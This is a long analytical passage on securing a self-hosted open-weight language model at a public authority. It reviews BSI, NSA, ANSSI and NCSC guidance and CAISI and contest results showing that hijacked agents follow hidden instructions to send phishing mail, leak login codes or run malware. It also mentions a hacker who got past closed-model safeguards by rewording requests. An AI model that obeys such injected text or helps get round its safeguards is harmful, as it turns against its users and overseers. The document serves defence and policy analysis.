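BSI followed in November 2025 with a guide to evasion attacks, which are inputs that get a working model to break its restrictions without changing its weights. They include jailbreaks and hidden instructions, known as indirect prompt injections. BSI had already called the latter an intrinsic vulnerability of models built into applications in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). According to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025), the new guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities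 that have chosen to run a pre-trained model, which includes the authority's technicians.

Attackers may write fluent instructions or use strings that look like nonsense to a person. Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary on the website of the IT company ayedo, lists invisible text, metadata and archive files among the hiding places. BSI groups its countermeasures into four levels:

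| Level | Examples | Use at the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Filters, clear separation of instructions from data, further training | Filters and separation |
| Data and execution | Sandboxing, minimum access rights | Both |
| Contact with other systems | Minimum rights to act, designs that separate trusted from untrusted work | The model can't act at all |
| Organisation | Labels on AI output, a traceable basis for decisions, incident response | All of them |

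One design pairs a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't act, with a privileged model, which can act but never reads that text. The authority needs only the quarantined model. In another design, the system commits to a plan of checkable steps before carrying them out, which makes it harder for text in a letter to add a step.

As a baseline, BSI suggests minimising what the model can do, labelling data and actions with the reasons behind them, and using structured prompts. A structured prompt puts markers around outside text to show the model that it is material to summarise. The application must remove these markers from incoming letters. Otherwise an applicant could type one to end the quoted section early and then add instructions. The model may still follow instructions inside the markers, because it learned the distinction only as a pattern in training. For the labels,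 the authority marks each summary as machine-written and has the model give a page number for every statement, so that a caseworker can quickly check a surprising claim.

BSI checked that all the countermeasures exist in current tools or software libraries. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) adds that the list is not exhaustive and that its value depends heavily on the individual case. The Decoder quotes BSI as writing that there is "no single bullet proof solution". Of the three baseline measures, limiting what the model can do is the most dependable, because it works even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

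### Whether open-weight models are easier to hijack

The best-known evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI tests models as agents that can use tools such as e-mail, and hides instructions in the material they read. In one scenario, CAISI used hidden instructions to direct the agent to write to everyone the user was due to meet and include a link that an attacker could control. Agents often followed such instructions.

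In 2025 CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away login details.

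Individual results differed just as widely. R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). V3.1 produced phishing e-mails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, and the leading US model in none (Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*). R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, against 8 per cent for the US models, but this matters less to the authority because its users are its own staff.

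OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison that anyone can download, so it could have shown whether open weights caused the large gap in hijacking results. NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking result for it. The gap may therefore reflect how DeepSeek trained its models more than its decision to publish them. NIST released the results with a statement by the US commerce secretary that American AI dominates, so the presentation was hardly neutral, but the measured differences are too large to dismiss.

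GLM-5.2, the newer Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI hid instructions in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and gave the attacker four goals. For each combination of hiding place and goal, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model over many rounds, for one goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

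The closed models had an advantage in this comparison because CAISI tested them with system-level safeguards, the filters and classifiers a provider runs around a model. It tested the open-weight models without any, as an organisation would have them after a download. The test is therefore a fair comparison of what customers receive, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the weights. An organisation could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

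Other tests rank the models differently. In July 2026 the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on its index of resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks. Another Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 81.13, and the closed model Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 93.08. F5 measures whether common attacks can make a model produce harmful output, not whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about the other.

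Closed models can be hijacked too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom worked on the most robust ones.

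A low success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each letter has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker needs only eight letters for a better than even chance that at least one works, and 139 if the chance is 0.5 per cent. Real attackers should do worse at first than the contestants, who could see the whole conversation, because an applicant would never see the summary.

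Using an open-weight model reduces this advantage. Anyone who learns which model the authority uses can download it and rewrite a letter until it works on their own copy, without sending anything the authority could notice. The letter might then work on the authority's system too, even though the copy lacks the authority's filters and prompts. ANSSI warns that knowing a model's weights can also improve other attacks.

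Choosing a newer model doesn't reliably protect against attacks. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that an average of 19.6 per cent of attack runs compromised the agent, as judged by a language model, or 15.4 per cent by a simpler automatic check. GPT-5.4 was compromised less often (12.6 per cent) than the older GPT-5 (26.3), but more often than the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4). The lowest figure, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, doesn't show that the model is robust, because those runs stopped early at a cost limit.

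None of these tests covers a 30-billion-parameter model that only writes summaries, so the authority has to measure its own system. Its technicians hide instructions, such as an order to describe the application as complete, in 300 invented letters and count how often the model follows them. Even if it never did, the true rate for similar letters could be as high as 1 per cent, and that figure wouldn't cover a determined attacker, who would write different letters.

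### What the hosting provider used to do

After the move to self-hosting, nobody watches for abuse, filters requests, patches the software or responds to incidents unless the organisation assigns these jobs.

Abuse monitoring changes the most. A provider looks for customers who use its model to write malware or plan crimes. The authority has more reason to worry about a caseworker who uses the model to summarise a neighbour's file, or an intruder who uses a stolen account to collect hundreds of summaries. NSA and its partners recommend watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which would catch the intruder. To find the caseworker, the authority has to compare requests with the cases assigned to that person.

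The model's refusals can't replace monitoring. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. An intruder who took over the authority's server would gain the use of a capable model that no provider monitors.

The authority can choose safety filters that suit its work. A general filter might block files about violence or drug use, which caseworkers may need to read. But a filter the authority writes itself has had far less testing than a large provider's, and somebody has to review what it blocks.

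Providers also get outside help that self-hosters have to arrange for themselves. OpenAI says CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could have controlled the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but later realised it could bypass those protections too.

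A government laboratory is unlikely to examine the authority's particular combination of application, search program and inference server. ANSSI recommends penetration tests, automated attacks on the model and manual tests by specialists before the system goes live (R23), and NSA and its partners want outside experts to take part. The authority should hire testers who try hidden instructions and ordinary software flaws together, because CAISI's attack worked only when it combined the two.

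### Open servers and flaws in the serving software

An inference server may answer anyone who can send it a request. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on a single machine, has no login by default. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet, in 130 countries. They collected the data over about ten months, so fewer were online at any one time. The count shows how easily people expose a server by mistake, but many of the servers were on home connections, so it doesn't measure how many organisations have done so.

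Strangers who find an open server can use its processors for free, slow it down for everyone else and look for flaws in its software. One such flaw, CVE-2024-37032, affected Ollama before version 0.1.34. An attacker who could reach the server could make it download a model from a site the attacker controlled. The download could overwrite other files on the machine, which could let the attacker run code there.

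CVE-2025-32444, a flaw in vLLM, a widely used inference server for larger installations, received the highest possible severity score. An optional component for spreading work across machines accepted pickle data through an unprotected network connection. An organisation that refused every pickle model file could therefore still have run a server that loaded pickle data from anyone who could reach it. Installations without the component were unaffected, and version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

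NSA and its partners recommend authentication and encryption for any programming interface the AI system exposes, and ask organisations to follow hardware makers' security notices. Neither they nor ANSSI discusses particular inference servers, so the technicians have to subscribe to the security notices for the one they choose. They should also switch off every component they don't need and check from another machine which connections the server accepts.

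### Protecting weights that anyone can download

NSA and its partners call model weights a particularly critical component because they embody costly computing power, possibly sensitive training data and improvements to algorithms. They recommend encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for secret keys) and isolating the weights "aggressively" in a vault or a highly restricted zone. This advice suits a company whose weights are its main asset, but the authority's weights are on a public website, so no one needs to break in to get them.

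An intruder who replaced the weights could plant a backdoor after the authority had finished its tests. The authority therefore needs the advice on protecting the weights' integrity, but can leave out most of the advice on keeping them secret.

| Measure | Public weights | Weights fine-tuned on case files |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights, keep keys in a hardware module | Little benefit | Needed, because a stolen copy may reveal case data |
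| Restrict who may read the weights | Little benefit | Needed |
| Require two people to change the weights | Needed | Needed |
| Compare checksums regularly | Needed | Needed |
| Return only text, no internal scores | Does nothing to keep the weights secret | Makes it harder to recover training data |
| Erase old copies securely | Not needed | Needed |

ANSSI's guidance fits this distinction better. Its advice on keeping weights secret applies mainly to proprietary models and models trained on sensitive data, while its integrity rule, R20, applies to every system.

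Encryption protects even a fine-tuned model's weights only while they are stored, for example on a stolen disk or backup. The inference server has to decrypt them before use, so an intruder with full control of the running machine could read them from memory. The same applies to the authority's case data. The document store, logs and summaries are better candidates for the vault than the 60 gigabytes of public weights, because the case data is secret whatever model the authority uses.

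A checksum covers the file on disk, but the server works from a copy in memory that may be weeks old. The authority's server therefore restarts every night and compares every file, including the chat template and settings, with the registry before loading it. The reference checksums are on a different machine, so someone who controlled the server couldn't change them.

### The authority's operating rules

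**Permissions.** The inference server accepts connections only from the summary application and the monitoring system. It can't reach the internet, the case database or e-mail. Technicians deliver updates from the administration network, so the server never has to download packages itself. Two people must approve any change to the model, the prompts or the firewall. Each caseworker may request 30 summaries a day, ten times the average, and needs a manager's permission for more.

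**Logs.** ANSSI recommends that organisations log the user's request, the input sent to the model, any additional data, what the filters did and the model's answer (R29). The request and the input can differ substantially, and an investigator needs both to reconstruct an attack.

Storing everything would put a second copy of most active case files in the log, without the access rights that protect the originals. The storage itself would cost little. A file of 20,000 tokens plus 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages is about 0.11 megabytes of text, so 6,000 summaries a day would produce roughly 650 megabytes, or 160 gigabytes in a working year.

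The authority instead records the caseworker, the time, the versions of the file and the passages, the model and prompt versions, and a hash of the exact input. An investigator can rebuild the input from these and check it against the hash, unless someone has since deleted the file. The authority accepts this limit because it has a duty to delete. The log also contains the full summary, because the model might word it differently if run again.

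NSA and its partners recommend backup storage in which nobody can alter log data. The authority uses storage that locks each entry for 90 days and then deletes the summary. It agreed the period with its data protection officer because ANSSI leaves how long to keep user data to the French data protection regulator. The AI system's administrators can't read the logs on their own, and reading them also creates a log entry.

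**Updates.** The technicians treat software and weights differently. If a flaw in the inference server lets an attacker run code, they install the fix within two working days, or disconnect the server if attackers are already using the flaw. They install other software updates on a set date each month. Before each update goes live, the test machine summarises the same 300 reference files with the old and new software. A program flags files where the two summaries leave out different facts, and caseworkers read those summaries.

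New weights are less urgent because they rarely fix a flaw that an attacker can use to break into the server. They may also change how the model behaves. NSA and its partners want a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever an organisation changes versions. The authority therefore repeats the quarantine procedure, the backdoor tests and the hidden-instruction test for each new version. Because this is so much work, it considers a new model only once a year, or sooner if the developer announces a serious defect.

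**Rollback.** NSA and its partners recommend being able to return quickly to the last known good state. For the authority, that state includes the weights, the server software, the prompts, the filters and the search index, because an old prompt may not work properly with a new model. The technicians keep the complete previous set on the server's disk and practise switching back to it every three months.

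Rolling back isn't always safe. If an update fixes a dangerous flaw but makes the summaries worse, rolling back restores the flaw. In that case the authority turns the service off and uses the manual procedure it set up under R15. If each summary normally saves 20 minutes, every caseworker loses an hour on a day without the model. That is unpleasant but tolerable, and the duty officer may order the shutdown at any time without asking a manager first.

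If a graphics card breaks, the 16-bit model no longer fits on the remaining card, but the authority can take the smaller step of switching to the 4-bit version. Running eight summaries at a time instead of ten, that version needs about 65 of the card's 80 gigabytes. If each summary still takes half a minute, the server can produce 7,680 in an eight-hour day, enough for the usual 6,000. The authority can make this switch only because it tested both versions and keeps both in its registry.

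If the technicians suspect an intruder, they disconnect the server, save its memory and disks for investigation, and rebuild it from the tamper-proof copy with new passwords and keys. Restoring the model doesn't correct the summaries it has already written. If the server was compromised for three days, there would be 18,000 of these, and the log shows which files they concern. Caseworkers start by checking the cases they decided during those three days, because a wrong decision may already have reached the applicant.

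## What the guidance implies for open release

An organisation that followed all this advice would treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, search it for backdoors and assume that it might follow instructions in a document sent by a stranger. None of the five agencies says in its guidance that it would prefer developers not to publish weights, and the warnings don't imply it.

The agencies' warnings mostly concern harm to the organisation that downloads a model. Opponents of open release worry more about harm to other people, for example if a criminal uses a freely available model to break into a hospital. Being careful about its own downloads doesn't protect the hospital from that attack, because the criminal can still use a model that other organisations have rejected.

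Malicious files and poisoned training data are reasons to check a download. To object to publishing weights, an agency would have to argue that the harm from misuse by others outweighs the benefits, and the five agencies have said little about that.

### What the 2023 Guidelines ask of developers

All five agencies signed the 2023 Guidelines, which contain the closest thing they have to a joint position. Under the heading "Release AI responsibly", the Guidelines tell developers to release a model only after a proper security evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming, and to inform users of known limitations and likely failures. The Guidelines don't cover tests of safety and fairness, and they don't distinguish between publishing weights and offering a model as an online service.

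Two other requests are hard for a publisher of weights to meet: that developers apply controls to prevent malicious use, and that they include automatic updates by default. A company that hosts its own model can do both. A publisher can train the model to refuse harmful requests and forbid misuse in the licence, but users can remove the refusals and ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it.

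Read strictly, these requests would rule out open release. The agencies probably didn't intend that, because they also tell organisations to obtain models and other components from "verified commercial, open source, and other third-party developers". They more likely had online services in mind and didn't work out what the same advice would mean for published weights.

### ANSSI on misuse and on free software

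In its threat report of 4 February 2026, ANSSI describes attackers who use generative AI to write phishing messages, invent company profiles, develop malware and search stolen data. Many of its examples involve closed services. It cites Google's finding that at least 20 attack groups linked to China and ten linked to Iran used Google's Gemini model in 2023 and 2024. It also describes "unrestricted" services such as WormGPT, which criminals sell for about $100 a month.

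ANSSI takes no position in the report on whether developers should publish weights. Its examples show that attackers can do a lot with closed models, but this is weak evidence that open models matter less, because misuse of open models is harder to track. Google could count the groups misusing Gemini because it runs the model, but nobody can count the people who misuse an open model on their own machines.

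The report also became outdated quickly. In February, ANSSI knew of no AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack by itself, but in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Five days after the threat report, ANSSI updated its policy on free software, a term it uses interchangeably with open source. In *L’ANSSI révise sa doctrine vis-à-vis du logiciel libre*, published on a French free software site, Dinot (2026) welcomed the change from a vague policy to a clear one. In *Open source*, ANSSI supports being "open-by-default", which means publishing source code and data unless this would expose sensitive material or operational settings. It warns of the limits of "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. ANSSI has paid for security evaluations of open-source software since 2017.

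This policy supports open source, which ANSSI defines by access to source code and the freedom to use, change and share it. The policy doesn't mention AI models or weights, so it isn't direct support for releasing open weights. ANSSI's support for open source also has limits, since it still uses proprietary software where necessary.

ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, discussed open source and AI before a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he called open source an essential lever but not the only solution, and said that people should examine how a project works, whether it will last and, where relevant, who pays for it. He also said that no current method can provide security guarantees for AI comparable to those for conventional software. ANSSI has a clear policy on source code and strong reservations about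 AI in general, but the threat report, the software policy and Strubel's testimony contain no position on publishing weights.

### BSI's answers to the Bundestag

The German parliament's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, for which BSI answered written questions. BSI (2023) listed phishing, malware and disinformation as possible misuses. It wanted the law to regulate AI according to its application and risk, with no separate rules for generative models. Under this approach, a hospital that used a model for diagnosis would face strict requirements whether or not the weights were public.

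The committee also asked about an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. BSI rejected the pause because nobody could effectively check compliance. Checking whether people had deleted a model they had downloaded would be at least as hard, though BSI did not discuss this.

BSI's most relevant answer concerned detecting machine-written text. Detection tools often work poorly, especially without access to the model's parameters. BSI therefore wanted selected government bodies or researchers to have confidential access to the parameters of models of a certain size and importance. This would fall between keeping the parameters secret and publishing them. BSI thus saw a benefit in letting some outsiders study the parameters, but its answer leaves unclear whether it would have supported or opposed publishing them.

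BSI gave no answer when asked how Europe could avoid depending entirely on foreign models. Its other answers date from a time when few capable open-weight models existed, so they are a poor guide to what it would say now.

### The Five Eyes and NCSC statements of 2026

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) stressed resilience in their call to action of 22 June 2026. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote that the timeline was "not years, it is months". Uren interprets the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from criminals, because "the genie is out of the bottle", a phrase the agencies did not use.

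The NCSC came closer to blaming open models in November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to company-hosted models, so only one of these two ways of getting a model depends on published weights. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and told organisations to get the basics right.

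The NCSC's remark doesn't show whether it supports open release, since someone who thinks open models make attacks cheaper could still favour publishing them. On 1 December it returned to the threat in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, writing that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The most capable of those models are closed.

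Australia and Canada signed both the 2023 Guidelines and the June statement. ASD's supply chain guidance and the Canadian list of ten actions help organisations use AI safely. Neither agency takes a position in these documents on whether developers should publish weights.

### How far the comparison with source code goes

Supporters of open weights often borrow arguments from open-source software, and in May 2026 the UK government had a dispute about keeping code public. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that NHS England closed public access to many of its code repositories, with estimates ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850, because AI had become so good at finding flaws. On 14 May the Government Digital Service and DSIT responded with guidance to keep publicly funded code open by default. Closing a repository leaves the flaws in place and shuts out people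 who might have reported them.

Under that guidance, a department that wants to close some code has to write a short threat model naming the attacker, what access to the code would add to the attacker's abilities, and how harm could realistically follow.

The case for open code doesn't settle whether to publish a particular model's weights, because that depends on what the model can do. An attacker who reads a program's source code still has to find a flaw and then reach a system that runs the program, whereas a downloaded model that is good at hacking is already a working tool, even if the model itself has no flaws. The weights of a model that mainly summarises documents would add little to an attacker's abilities.

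| | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | Instructions written by people | Billions of numbers |
| How they find a fault | Read the code and run tests | Run tests and study the model's internal activity |
| How they correct it | Change the faulty lines | Usually train the model further, then test it again |
| What they need to rebuild it | The source code and ordinary tools | The training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power |
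| What happens to old copies | They keep working | They keep working |

The last row is the same for both, since nobody can recall published source code either. But a program's users usually want the corrected version, and installing it removes most of the danger. Someone who misuses a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one, so the inability to recall it is a much stronger objection when the concern is misuse. For an honest user such as the authority, the lack of central patching mainly means extra work.

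Strubel similarly told the Assemblée nationale that a simple patch can't correct an AI model, because changing it means retraining it. He added that when a model behaves strangely, investigators often can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. ANSSI's *Sélection d'un logiciel libre* (2025) advises organisations to check a project's security contact, its public procedure for handling flaws and how fast it fixes critical ones. The authority can look for a contact on a model's page, but repair speed is little use as a criterion if the developer has never corrected published weights.

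### Arguments for publishing weights, and replies

Openness helps people inspect a model, but much less than the comparison with open-source software suggests. Tools such as backdoor scanners need access to the weights, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research does too. But nobody can read weights as they would read code. Özcan and colleagues also object that the word "open" often exaggerates how much a developer has disclosed, because outsiders can't reproduce a model without its training code and data.

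**Independence.** An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer does. ANSSI also values users' freedom to take over an open-source software project if its maintainers abandon it, but few organisations could do this for a large model. The authority could fine-tune its copy but not train a successor, so it would depend on a developer for the next model.

Many organisations could also depend on the same weights. On 13 May 2026 Strubel warned that the massive, uniform spread of AI models could create a "monoculture" with systemic weaknesses, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026). He did not single out open models. A closed model with millions of users carries the same risk, although its provider can correct every user's version at once.

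**Misuse.** Developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap persisted, keeping the most capable models closed would give defenders about half a year to prepare for each new ability. A well-run organisation can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital that depends on ten-year-old equipment may be unable to replace it.

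Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on defence. He cites, among other examples, a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten breaches of their usage rules, and the hacker got round each by rewording the request. This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can fail, but it can't show how many other people the safeguards stopped, because those people left no victims for researchers to study.

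Better defences would help against every kind of model, so they are worth having even if governments also restrict some releases. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the few models that would substantially help an attacker, but it is a weak one when a model's abilities are already widely available. A general objection to open weights would not distinguish between these cases. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, would focus controls on specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical flaws. Either approach needs tests that can measure those abilities before release, because a release cannot be undone.

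### Three complaints about the guidance

Some of the guidance is too general to act on, because the agencies ask for a "trusted" source or an audit without saying what would pass. The forum commenter who found the Canadian guide weak for practitioners thought it too general, and specialists at ANSSI's crisis exercise wanted standardised criteria for choosing a model. The agencies could reply that they write for everyone from small firms to ministries, and that detailed advice soon goes out of date. But ANSSI's precise advice to forbid pickle files is still sound more than two years later.

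**The guidance could steer buyers towards large closed providers.** De Gregorio argues that laws holding developers responsible for later misuse favour closed models, because developers who publish weights can't see or control what users do. The agencies' advice creates no liability, but it could have a similar effect. If a buyer's checklist asks for a contract, a threat model from the developer and automatic updates, a large provider can supply all of them, while a free download comes with almost none.

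The list of outside contributors to the 2023 Guidelines may add to suspicion of bias toward large providers, but it is weak evidence. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face. However, universities and research institutes also contributed, and OpenAI has since published open weights. The agencies also warn against putting sensitive data into public chatbots and against depending on one supplier, advice that does little to help the large providers.

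Strubel told the inquiry that buyers of security software often choose the products that market analysts favour, because doing so feels safer for the person choosing. Advice to prefer "reputable" AI providers could easily have the same effect, even without any bias. The agencies could counter this by stating which checks can replace a contract when a model has no vendor.

**The guidance ignores misuse.** Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model with little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. They are criticising the general lack of common standards, but the agencies' guidance doesn't supply them. The agencies could answer that a hospital needs the same defences whichever model its attacker uses, and that in the UK a separate body, AISI, studies misuse.

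That is a good answer for the hospital but a poor one for developers. The 2023 Guidelines tell developers to prevent malicious use, and De Gregorio explains why access controls, rate limits and monitoring stop working once the weights are public. A developer who wanted to follow the Guidelines and publish weights would need to know which dangerous abilities to test for and what result should stop the release, but the Guidelines specify neither.

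### What the authority could publish itself

Other authorities hear about the summaries and ask for a copy of the system. By sharing it, the authority would become a publisher and take on some of the duties it wished its own supplier had.

The authority can share the code of the summary application and the search program after removing passwords and server addresses. It keeps its firewall rules, filter settings and exact prompts private, since an applicant could use them to rehearse an attack. This fits ANSSI's exception for operational settings. The system must still be safe if these details leak, so the authority doesn't count their secrecy as a protection.

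Suppose the authority later fine-tunes the model on the fictional case files its staff have written. The new weights would contain no applicant's data and would add almost nothing to what a criminal could do with the original model, which is already public. If the developer's licence allows it, the authority can publish the new weights in safetensors format, with its test results, known weaknesses, checksums and a security contact.

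If 40 other authorities download the weights and someone then finds a serious defect, the authority that released the weights can't replace those copies. It therefore invites downloaders to leave an e-mail address for warnings. The warnings won't reach everyone who has a copy, because some downloaders won't leave an address and others will pass the model on.

The authority would never publish weights fine-tuned on real case files. If someone extracted an applicant's medical history from the weights a year later, the authority could take down its own copy but not the copies others had already downloaded.
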